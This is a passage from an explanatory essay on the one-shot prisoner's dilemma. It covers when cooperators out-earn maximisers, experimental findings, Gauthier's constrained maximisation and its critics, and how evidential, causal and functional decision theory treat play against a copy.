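
Maximiser: 1 + 4(1 − a)x

Cooperators do better when 3a − 1 is greater than (1 − a)x. If half the population cooperates, a must be above 3/7, or about 43%, for this to hold. Whatever the mixture, cooperators do better when a is above 1/2 and maximisers do better when a is below 1/3.

When a is between those values, cooperators earn more than maximisers while cooperators are rare and less once they are common. With a = 0.4, for instance, both types average 1.8 when a third of the population cooperates. If people gradually adopt whichever rule earns more, the population will settle at that mixture, where neither rule has an advantage.

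### Whether it pays to be a maximiser

In *Rational Rationality*, Panchekha draws the usual conclusion that when people are paired at random, each does better by becoming rational, because they either start defecting on cooperators or stop cooperating with defectors. But he says a society constantly playing one-shot dilemmas would be better off if everyone irrationally cooperated. He therefore rejects the slogan that rationality is winning. He thinks it works for one-person games, but in games with several players, winning often depends on the others acting as you want.

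The claim that each person gains is true of single acts, since defecting always earns more against the same partner. But becoming a maximiser may also affect whom you meet. Suppose a = 0.6 and half the population cooperates. A cooperator then faces another cooperator 80% of the time and averages 2.4. If she defected but went on meeting the same people, she would average 4.2. If she became a maximiser and began meeting the people that maximisers meet, she would face a cooperator only 20% of the time and average 1.8. Panchekha allows for something similar in a footnote, where he says that people may have good reasons to hide their rationality from others. Here, though, she would do worse by becoming a maximiser even if nobody found out.

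The "why ain'cha rich?" argument is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. The argument here would be that maximising can't be rational because pairs of cooperators end up richer than pairs of maximisers. But under random pairing, maximisers are the richer group in every mixture, so the argument would count against cooperating. When a is between 1/3 and 1/2, which group is poorer depends on how many people cooperate. By this argument, a cooperator's rule would then go from rational to irrational because strangers had changed theirs, even though his own reasoning was the same.

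Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the richer group's choice in Newcomb's problem, but under random pairing it recommends defecting, as does causal decision theory (CDT), because your choice is no evidence of what a randomly chosen stranger will do. The two theories can disagree only if you take your own choice as evidence about your partner's, as you might if the two of you thought alike.

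The comparison between a pair of maximisers and a pair of cooperators seems powerful because it changes both players' choices at once. Two cooperators get 3 each. If you alone switch to defecting, you go from 3 to 5, and if your partner then switches too, you drop to 1. If your partner switches first, you drop from 3 to 0, and your own switch brings you back up to 1. In either order, your own defection raises your payoff and your partner's lowers it by more, so maximisers who meet each other do badly because of their partners' choices.

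Someone who sets a rule for both players, such as a legislator or a parent with two children, should compare 3 with 1 and tell both to cooperate. A single player controls only her own move, so she should compare 5 with 3 and 1 with 0. The claim that "no other rule predictably leaves its followers better off" therefore has no definite meaning in this game until someone specifies who else will follow the rule.

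### Players who want something besides points

Many people say a decent person would simply cooperate, and that may be good advice. But if she cooperates out of concern for the other player, she isn't in the dilemma described above, because she cares about more than her own points.

Suppose the payoffs are dollars, and a player values each dollar the other receives at a fraction w of a dollar of her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. Defecting therefore still dominates if w is below 1/4. If w is above 2/3, cooperating dominates, and she cooperates as a maximiser. If w is between 1/4 and 2/3, her best move is the opposite of the other player's.

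Caring about the rule has a similar effect. If breaking it would bother her as much as losing more than $2, cooperating is again her best choice whatever the other player does. If instead she minds defecting only when the other player cooperates, and minds it as much as losing $3, then exploiting a cooperator is worth $2 to her rather than $5. In that case she does better by cooperating if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, and by defecting otherwise.

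The right choice for a player with such feelings can therefore depend on what she expects. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) builds a theory of the one-shot game around this point, in which players care about more than their own payoffs but aren't sure how altruistic their partners are. In this theory, cooperation depends on players' beliefs about each other's altruism, and on how well those beliefs hold up when players allow that they might be wrong, rather than on altruism alone.

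Unlike any of these people, the rule-bound cooperator in the pairing table wants the points as much as the maximiser does and still follows the rule.

### What people do when they play once

Experimenters control the money in a game, but not how much the players care about each other or about fairness. A person who gives up money by cooperating isn't maximising her earnings, but she may still be serving her own ends well.

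People often give up money in this way. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) used eight versions of the game with different payoffs. In their largest experiment, 1,609 people recruited online each played one version once, against one other person. In a smaller experiment, students and online workers played all eight versions but learned no results until the end, so each game was still one-shot. One version had incentives close to those of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. It paid 800 for exploiting a cooperator, 500 for mutual cooperation, 200 for mutual defection and 20 for being exploited.

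| Players | Games each person played | Cooperation across the eight versions | Cooperation in the 800, 500, 200, 20 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,609 online workers | One | 47–64% | 53% |
| 160 online workers | Eight, without feedback | 40–60% | 40% |
| 162 students | Eight, without feedback | 28–49% | 38% |

With 53% of people cooperating, a cooperator in that version could expect about 274 and a defector about 518, slightly more than the 500 that everyone would have earned if all had cooperated. Real populations can evidently contain enough cooperators for defectors to do very well.

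However, few of these cooperators seem to have been following a fixed rule. Among people who played all eight versions, only 8% of the students and 13% of the online workers cooperated every time, while 25% and 17% defected every time. Everyone else switched between cooperating and defecting as the payoffs changed. Someone who wanted only money would have defected every time, since defecting pays more in all eight versions.

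Researchers disagree about which payoffs people respond to. Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the risk of being the only cooperator best explained differences in cooperation across one-shot games, while the temptation to exploit a cooperator best explained them across games repeated a fixed number of times. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed Mengel's one-shot data, keeping only games in which defection strictly dominates and mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff. In the 36 remaining games, the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant. In their own experiments, the most consistent finding was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection. That difference matters to someone who compares groups, but not to a maximiser who holds the other player's move fixed.

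People who expected their partner to cooperate were also much more likely to cooperate themselves. This fits the person who dislikes taking advantage of cooperators, but people's own inclination to cooperate may instead have led them to expect cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by the political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes suggesting that people often use their own tendencies to predict how others will act.

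### Cooperating without knowing the other's move

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky found that many people defect when they know the other player's move, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't.

Their participants played a series of one-shot games, each against a different student. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) notes that they played without feedback. In some games, participants learned the other student's move before choosing.

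| What the participant knew | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The other student had defected | 97% | 3% |
| The other student had cooperated | 84% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other student's move | 63% | 37% |

A player who would defect whether the other player cooperates or defects ought to defect without knowing which the other will do. Economists call this the sure-thing principle. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility, and they gave the same explanation for how people approach Newcomb's problem. One-boxers would object to the comparison, because a stranger's move, unlike the predictor's, is unrelated to yours.

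The effect seems real, but it is often much smaller than in Shafir and Tversky's original experiment. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) lists four later studies that used the same three conditions. In all four, people defected least when they didn't know the other's move. In the original experiment, the defection rate was 21 percentage points lower when people didn't know the other's move than when they knew the other had cooperated. The difference was 18 points in one of the later studies and between 2 and 5 points in the other three.

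Some psychologists thought that the 63% figure broke the laws of probability, because an overall rate should lie between the rates for the separate cases, here 84% and 97%. They turned to models borrowed from quantum mechanics. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) argues that this was unnecessary. The conflict arises only if everyone who hasn't learned the other's move is still certain of it. Many players are presumably unsure, and if unsure players cooperate more, ordinary probability can accommodate the result. But the paper also proves that its model can match any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100%, so the model can't explain why unsure players cooperate more.

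Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, offer an explanation of cooperation in which players are selfish but can do little calculation. They used a game from Shafir and Tversky's study that paid 85 for exploiting a cooperator, 75 for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 25 for being exploited. A player in their model treats cooperating and defecting as two separate gambles, imagines one result from each, and picks the move with the better result. She may therefore compare cooperating with a cooperator, which pays 75, with defecting on a defector, which pays 30. Cooperating then looks better by 45, but the comparison is mistaken because a single partner can't make both moves. The other three possible comparisons favour defecting, by 5, 10 and 60.

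If the other player is equally likely to make either move, and the chance of thinking of a comparison is proportional to the difference between its payoffs, the player thinks of the mistaken comparison 45 times in 120, or about 37% of the time. Shafir and Tversky observed the same rate. Once the player knows the other's move, she can no longer make this mistake, so she almost always defects.

This explanation usefully identifies what goes wrong, but one matching number isn't strong evidence for it. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* predicts a rate of 35% from quite different assumptions. The explanation also doesn't account for the 16% of choices that were cooperative when participants knew the other player had already cooperated. Those participants gave up money even though they faced no uncertainty, which suggests that some of them cared about treating a cooperator fairly.

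### Intelligence, consistency and earnings

If cooperating in a one-shot game is sometimes a mistake, better reasoners should do it less. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found that people who scored higher on a test of general intelligence were more likely to defect. According to Nobandegani and colleagues, the game had the same payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0).

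Kanazawa and Fontaine explain the result by human evolution. They argue that our ancestors rarely dealt with anonymous strangers they would never meet again, so people have trouble grasping that a laboratory game is such an encounter, and more intelligent people have less trouble. The finding doesn't depend on this explanation, since intelligent people might be quicker to see that defection dominates.

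Intelligent people are not necessarily less cooperative in general. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes research by Yamagishi and colleagues that also linked self-interested choices to higher IQ, but the self-interested people were better at adopting long-term strategies and might behave selfishly only when they expect no future consequences.

Repeated play gives a maximiser a reason to cooperate, because the other player may stop cooperating if she defects now. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, studied this kind of game with 256 participants in Nottingham. They gave each person 25 choices about dividing points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, and measured how closely the choices fitted the maximisation of some consistent set of preferences. They then split participants into four groups by score and,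 without telling them, matched people only within their own group.

Each pair played at least one round, and after every round they had a 75% chance of playing another together. A player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 48 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection, and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The most consistent quarter of participants cooperated in nearly 80% of the later rounds, compared with about 50% for everyone else. Over the whole experiment, this quarter earned about 5 points more per round than the others.

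A maximiser may choose to cooperate in this game if it is likely to be repeated. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects in every later round. If there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, you will play four rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192, while defecting from the start earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. If you were certain to play only one round, defecting would be the better move.

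The measure of rationality did not predict participants' first choices, so the more consistent participants didn't start out more cooperative. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues attribute the later difference to more consistent people making fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies, and so provoking less retaliation. People with higher intelligence scores also cooperated more and earned more, but mainly because they kept better track of how their strategy required them to respond to the other player's moves.

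These results support the idea that rational people do better in repeated games when they play with each other. They don't show that a consistent person would earn more among inconsistent partners, because the researchers never mixed the groups. In terms of the population arithmetic above, participants played only with their own type.

Very few people behave like the maximisers of theory, even in repeated games. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeatedly against a computer and told them beforehand that it would cooperate until they defected, then defect from that point on. Players therefore didn't have to guess the computer's strategy, and they had no other person's earnings to care about. Only 1–3% followed rational-choice theory's predictions in every game, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

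## The same dilemma when players can see what kind of player they face

A rule-bound cooperator does badly among strangers because she cooperates with everyone, including people who will exploit her. If she could tell beforehand what kind of player she was facing, she could cooperate with other cooperators and defect against everyone else, which would leave maximisers with nobody to exploit.

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this possibility. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) starts from two versions of a story about a party. Jane wants to go only if Brian stays away. In one version, Brian will come unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, which has nothing to do with Jane, so she can treat his movements as fixed. In the other, Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, so each has to guess what the other will choose, and that choice depends on the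 other's guess about them. Gauthier held that maximising works well when the surroundings are fixed and fails when they respond to the chooser. He argued that maximisers in the second kind of situation fall further short of their own aims than some other people do.

Gauthier's remedy, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is to become a constrained maximiser, a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma with people she takes to be like herself and defects against everyone else. She wants points as much as a plain maximiser does, but she will pass up the 5 she could get by exploiting another constrained maximiser. Gauthier claimed that it is rational to become this kind of player and then to act like one.

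### When constraint pays

Gauthier was answering the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who makes agreements and breaks them whenever doing so benefits him. If nobody can see what the Foole is like, his policy works, because he can make agreements with constrained maximisers and get 5 by breaking them instead of 3 by keeping them. Gauthier replied that people who know what the Foole is like won't make agreements with him. If everyone's disposition is perfectly visible, plain maximisers always get 1, while constrained maximisers get 3 with each other and 1 with everyone else.

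Since real people are harder to read than that, Gauthier also considered "translucent" players, whose dispositions others can judge with more success than guesswork but without certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation, which uses three probabilities:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
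- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a plain one mistakes him for one of her own kind, so that he exploits her.

In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. Compared with that baseline, a constrained maximiser gains 2 when she cooperates with another and loses 1 when a plain maximiser exploits her. A plain maximiser gains 4 whenever he exploits someone. On average they get:

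Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

Plain maximiser: 1 + 4rq

Constraint pays if 2rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 4rq. Dividing by 2rq and rearranging gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must be above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2.17 |
| 90% | 2.06 |

Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and are exploited in 20% of their meetings with plain maximisers. The ratio of recognition to exploitation is then 4, and constrained maximisers do better than plain ones if they make up more than a fifth of the population. When they make up half, they average 1.7 and plain maximisers average 1.4. When they make up a tenth, they average 0.98 and plain maximisers average 1.08.

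When people tend to meet their own kind but can't recognise it, cooperators can do better while they are rare and worse once they are common. The reverse is true here, because a rare constrained maximiser mostly meets people who want to exploit her. She has many chances to mistake one of them for a cooperator and few chances to cooperate with someone like herself. Gauthier's argument can therefore explain why people in a mostly constrained population should stay constrained, but not how such a population could arise from plain maximisers who make occasional mistakes about each other.

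### Choosing a disposition is also a game

The calculation treats r as fixed. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier insists that players choosing a move must allow for others reasoning about them, but lets players choosing a disposition take everyone else's disposition as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly objects that the argument works for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, but not for rational people who are all choosing strategically.

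The objection is sound, but treating the choice of disposition as a separate game partly repairs the argument. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, two players who each choose a disposition before they meet can expect these payoffs.

| | Other is constrained | Other is plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Become constrained** | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **Stay plain** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is to become constrained if the other player is constrained and to stay plain if the other is plain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one. In this example, a player should become constrained if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will.

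Cooperating is never worthwhile in the original game, but visibility makes it worthwhile for players who expect to meet enough other cooperators. This improves maximisers' prospects but doesn't guarantee them the better outcome. The choice is easy only when visibility is perfect, because a constrained player then never does worse than a plain one and does better whenever she meets another constrained player.

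### Two players waiting for each other

On Gauthier's definition, a constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate. Mintoff points out that two constrained maximisers won't necessarily cooperate, even if each knows what the other is like. If neither expects the other to cooperate, both will defect and still fit the definition.

Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would close the gap, but this would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested relying on a different sign, such as whether the other player would cooperate if she moved second and had seen the first player cooperate. Mintoff objects that a trustworthy person may not trust others. He would return cooperation he had seen, but would defect out of fear if both players had to move at once. Campbell's definition would require a constrained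 maximiser to cooperate with this person while knowing that he was about to defect.

The philosopher Peter Danielson made the problem more concrete by treating each disposition as a computer program that can read and run other programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some pairs of programs never reach a decision. For example, a program that copies its opponent's move may loop forever when paired with one that does the opposite of its opponent's move. But Danielson wrote an approximation of constrained maximisation that cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors.

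Danielson also found a program that does better, the reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only with players that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. Unconditional cooperators would cooperate either way, so the reciprocal cooperator exploits them by defecting.

| | Against a constrained maximiser | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
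|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser gets** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator gets** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Against these four opponents, the reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximiser and sometimes does better. Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would become moral. This result is awkward for him because the reciprocal cooperator, who cheats the people who would never cheat her, is an unlikely model of morality.

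Her advantage depends on having unconditional cooperators to exploit, though. If unsuccessful types die out or change their disposition, unconditional cooperators will become scarce, because they get 0 from every reciprocal cooperator they meet. Once they are gone, the two programs earn the same. Other players could also refuse to cooperate with anyone they see exploiting unconditional cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator would then lose 2 each time she met one of these players, getting 1 instead of 3, and gain 2 each time she met an unconditional cooperator. She would gain overall only if unconditional cooperators outnumbered the players who refuse. Which disposition earns most therefore depends on which others are present, even when all players can see what kind of player they face.

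### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Suppose a constrained maximiser has recognised another and is sure the other will cooperate. Defecting would now yield 5 and cooperating only 3. Gauthier says cooperating is still rational, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in your interests to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it may be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that acting on it is therefore rational.

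Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One of them plans to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The intended victim's best defence is to become someone who ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. He manages this, but the other has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, the victim should keep the coconut and die.

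Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later revised his principle so that people need not act on a disposition once they learn that acquiring it has made their lives worse. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life. The disposition had therefore done him more good than harm, so under the revised principle he should still die for the coconut. The principle could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of acting. That would save the man on the island, but the principle would no longer support keeping a promise once the promise has brought its benefit.

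Another of Parfit's cases comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats are now useless, prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and being insane is in his interests for the moment. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts would therefore be rational too, even though it does nothing to persuade the robber and defeats the man's purpose.

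Gauthier's defence was that a fully rational person judges whole policies first, then judges the acts they require on that basis. He also doubted that anyone could form an intention while believing that it would be irrational to carry it out. Mintoff reports that the philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Lewis replied that a disposition is distinct from an act and can be judged differently. Mintoff adds that people can sometimes acquire such intentions by exposing themselves to outside influences. If they couldn't, the same obstacle would stop a maximiser from becoming constrained once he realised what it involved.

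Parfit seems right about the acts. In his examples, a useful disposition leads to acts that serve none of the agent's ends, and it is hard to see what calling those acts rational would add. But this doesn't help the plain maximiser to earn more. Under the ordinary self-interest theory that Parfit contrasts with Gauthier's, people should also acquire dispositions that benefit them, if they can. Someone who would drop the disposition at the last moment hasn't really acquired it, and anyone who can read him accurately will defect. Whether or not philosophers call his choice rational, he can get the 3 only by becoming a person who would pass up the 5.

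### Whether people can read each other

In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) argues that the whole approach rests on the mistaken idea that people reliably reveal their strategic dispositions through their faces or in other ways. Game theorists call this idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. As evidence against it, Binmore points to the many successful deceptions that newspapers report.

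Binmore also doubts that people who cooperate in experiments have a settled disposition to do so. More than half of newcomers cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but he says that most players get close to the equilibrium after about ten trials. Two independent surveys of research on related games, in which players can contribute to a common fund, found that 90% of participants ended up contributing nothing. He concludes that newcomers bring habits from everyday life, where they deal with the same people repeatedly, and drop those habits as they learn what game they are in. If so, someone who correctly predicted a newcomer's first move could still be wrong about her later ones.

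Other researchers have found that people can predict at least a single choice. In 1993 the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then played a one-shot dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices, with substantially better accuracy than chance. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) cites a 2014 study by Israel and colleagues, which suggests that watching 30 seconds of conversation before a game is enough to predict better than chance.

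However, identifying types better than chance may not be enough to make constraint the better strategy. Suppose a constrained maximiser correctly identifies any partner's type with probability a, and two players' mistakes are independent. Then p is a², because both must be right, and q is 1 − a. With the standard payoffs, if half the population is constrained, constraint is the better strategy only if a is above about 77%. The threshold is 88% if a tenth is constrained, and 73% even if nearly everyone is.

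These figures are somewhat too strict, because Gauthier ignored cases in which only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other. The one who recognises her partner cooperates, and her partner defects by mistake. Franssen includes these cases. With the payoffs used here, they help constrained maximisers on average, since 5 and 0 average 2.5, while mutual defection gives each player only 1. Counting them lowers the required accuracy in a half-constrained population from 77% to about 68%, which is still well above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

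Accuracy would also change as players adapted. Gauthier argued that anyone who wants the benefits of constraint should learn to detect insincerity, and that failing to do so is the real irrationality. But plain maximisers have a reason to learn to fake sincerity. In a population where half the players are constrained maximisers, a plain maximiser gains 0.2 points per game if q rises by a tenth, four times the 0.05 that a constrained maximiser gains if it falls by a tenth.

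### When others choose their partners

People often choose whom to deal with. In 2009 Phil Goetz argued in *Rationalists lose when others choose* that this puts rational people at a disadvantage. An employer or a lover would prefer someone with an irrational bias in their favour to someone who helps only while it serves his own interests. An official granting a security clearance would prefer someone who loves the country emotionally to someone who loves it for reasons, because the second person might change his mind on learning one new fact. Goetz expected that brain scans and shared source code would make minds easier to inspect. Powerful people would then reward those who served them instead of pursuing their own interests, until the people they chose were less like independent agents and more like subroutines.

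Many readers replied that choosers in these examples care about their partners' goals and don't object to rationality. Two lovers who value each other's happiness as much as their own will each want the other to be as rational as possible, because rational people are better at getting what they want. Likewise, a competent person who wants the business to succeed is more useful to an employer than an incompetent one. Other readers said that a rational person who knows that others are predicting her will take this into account when choosing a whole strategy, so she can be as reliable as someone with a helpful bias.

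Goetz answered that a biased person is still more dependable than a calculating one. He conceded that his argument could be restated as a claim that choosers favour people whose goals include helping others, but he thought this made no difference because the same people would succeed either way.

It does make a difference to whether rational agents win. If an altruist gets the job and enjoys helping her employer, she is serving her own ends well, so her success doesn't show that irrational agents do better. The selfish applicant loses because of what he wants, however well he reasons. But Goetz's argument still has some force against him. If he cares only about his own points, and others can see this, he might get more by learning to care about something else.

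### Preferences that evolve when others can see them

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, model how such changes could spread through a population. Each of their players has an altruism score d between 0 and 1, and values an outcome at

(1 − d) × own payoff + d × other player's payoff

Players choose rationally according to these values, but those who earn more actual points have more offspring. The offspring inherit their altruism, with occasional mutations. The model assumes that everyone knows exactly how altruistic everyone else is. Salahshour and Couzin suggest that this could hold in small groups or where people have reputations.

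When exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points, cooperation evolves as long as mutual cooperation earns more than 4. Some players then become altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector, so they cooperate with altruists and defect against selfish players. Caring about others loses altruists points, but being visibly altruistic brings them more cooperation from others.

This mechanism fails with the standard payoffs because nobody would cooperate only with cooperators. As with the players who valued each other's dollars, anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator would also cooperate with a defector. Salahshour and Couzin's formulas imply that if mutual cooperation paid 4.5 instead of 3, players with scores between 0.1 and 0.2 would cooperate only with cooperators.

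Visible altruism therefore cannot always replace constrained maximisation. In the standard dilemma, a player needs a more specific feeling, a reluctance to defect that applies only against cooperators.

### Rules that cover several games

Heller and Winter's players follow rules of thumb that treat different games alike, and they don't need any special feelings to do so. A shop does the same when it refuses all late returns, even in exceptional cases, because "it is against our policy". In one of Heller and Winter's examples, two people play either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, each with probability one half.

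| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 9 each |
| One defects on a cooperator | 9.5 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 8.5 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |

Before chance determines which game they play, each player chooses whether to distinguish between the two games or treat them as one. Each then sees the other's choice and makes a move. If both distinguish between the games and play an equilibrium in each, they get 1 in the dilemma and at most 9 in the stag hunt, for an average of at most 5.

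If both players treat the two games as one, they can each get 9 every time. A player who doesn't distinguish between the games gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator, because she can expect (9.5 + 8.5)/2 = 9, the same as from cooperating. She also gains nothing by starting to distinguish between them, because the other player will see that she has changed her rule and will defect in both. Both players therefore cooperate even in the dilemma.

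This avoids part of Parfit's objection. A constrained maximiser knows that she would gain more by defecting and cooperates anyway. Heller and Winter's player does not know this when she moves, because her rule ignores the difference between the games. Cooperating is among her best options given what she attends to. But she could have attended to the difference, and would score half a point more in the dilemma if she did so without the other player noticing.

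The method also needs a second game that penalizes defection enough. In the standard dilemma, defecting against a cooperator scores 2 points more than cooperating. If the second game is equally common, defecting against a cooperator in it must score at least 2 points less than cooperating. Otherwise, players who treat the two games as one would still gain by defecting.

Heller and Winter say that many of their results also hold when players observe each other's rules only some of the time. If players can't observe them at all, then in every equilibrium everyone makes the best available move in each game separately, so both defect in the dilemma.

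## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy or a similar reasoner

Two players who can't observe each other may still know that they think alike. In the extreme case, you play the dilemma once against an exact copy of yourself, who sits in an identical room and hears the same instructions. You care only about your own points, and the copy cares only about its own. If the same reasoning in the same circumstances always leads to the same move, you will either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 each. The outcomes where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 won't happen.

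Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating, because you are certain to get 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Functional decision theory (FDT) agrees, because you and the copy compute the same rule, so its output determines both choices. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting, because your move has no effect on the copy's and the usual dominance argument still applies. A causal agent who plays a copy therefore gets 1, and can predict this in advance.

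### A Newcomb problem for each player

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. His argument is easiest to follow in a version where each of two players may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves theirs.

| | Other leaves the $1,000 | Other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the $1,000** | $1,000,000 each | $0 for you, $1,001,000 for the other |
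| **Take the $1,000** | $1,001,000 for you, $0 for the other | $1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since taking the $1,000 is better whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both leave it than if both take it. It also looks much like Newcomb's problem. Each player can take $1,000, and nothing she does now can causally affect whether she gets the million. The remaining difference is that in Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction of her choice, while here it depends on the other player's choice.

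Lewis removed this difference by pointing out that nobody needs to make an actual prediction. The million only has to depend on some process that could be used to predict her choice, whether that process happens before, during or after the choice. One good way to predict what a person will do is to watch a replica of her in the same situation. If the other player is similar enough to her, his choice is such a process. The same is true from his side, so the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

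With the standard payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma does not match Newcomb's problem exactly. Defecting adds 2 to a player's payoff against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while taking the second box in Newcomb's problem adds the same amount in either case. This difference changes how similar the players must be for evidential reasoning to favor cooperating, but it doesn't change the arguments on each side.

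If Lewis is right, people who one-box in Newcomb's problem should also cooperate with a copy. The dispute over one-boxers' riches carries over too. People who cooperate with their copies get 3 points and people who defect get 1, but a causal theorist will say that each cooperator could have got 2 more by defecting, because her copy was going to cooperate anyway. Lewis himself thought it rational to defect however alike the players were.

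### How alike the players must be

Suppose the other player is only an imperfect copy, who makes the same move as you with probability p, whichever move you make. On average you then get:

Cooperating: 3p

Defecting: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating has the higher average payoff when 7p is greater than 5, so EDT recommends it when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. With p = 0.8, cooperating averages 2.4 and defecting averages 1.8. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version with the million, it is only 50.05%, because $1,000 is so small by comparison.

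EDT's recommendation depends on how much the probability that the other player cooperates changes with your own move. If that probability is c when you cooperate and d when you defect, EDT recommends cooperating when 3c is greater than 1 + 4d. The probability p is therefore not simply how often two players make the same move. Two people who each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other, will match in about 90% of their games. But if you are one of them, the other cooperates with probability 95% whatever you do, so cooperating averages 2.85 and defecting averages 4.8.

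Ordinary human similarity is probably not enough to meet this condition. Suppose you consider every possible share of cooperators equally likely and treat your own choice as your first piece of evidence. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 2/3 chance that the next person will choose as you did. This is just below 5/7, so EDT recommends defecting. If you already know something about how other people play, your own choice is even weaker evidence.

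For FDT, similarity between the players supports cooperation only if their reasoning is related. If two players usually make the same move because they grew up in the same town, but reach their moves by unrelated reasoning, EDT may recommend cooperating. FDT recommends defecting because neither player's rule determines what the other does, just as eating the herb in the earlier example doesn't determine who has the gene.

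### Hofstadter's superrational players

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares rational players to schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13. The children all get 39 without influencing each other, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. Likewise, if reasoning alone determines what to do in the dilemma, all rational players must make the same move. They will either all cooperate or all defect, and since each prefers that they all cooperate, Hofstadter concludes that each should cooperate.

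Hofstadter called such players superrational. They are rational, they count on each other to be rational, they count on each other to count on this, and so on. He thought they should cooperate even if the other players' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes.

To test the idea, he wrote to twenty friends and offered them real money from *Scientific American*. Each friend chose one move to play against all nineteen others, with the usual payoffs in dollars. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He asked them to make as much money for themselves as they could and told them that they were all about equally bright.

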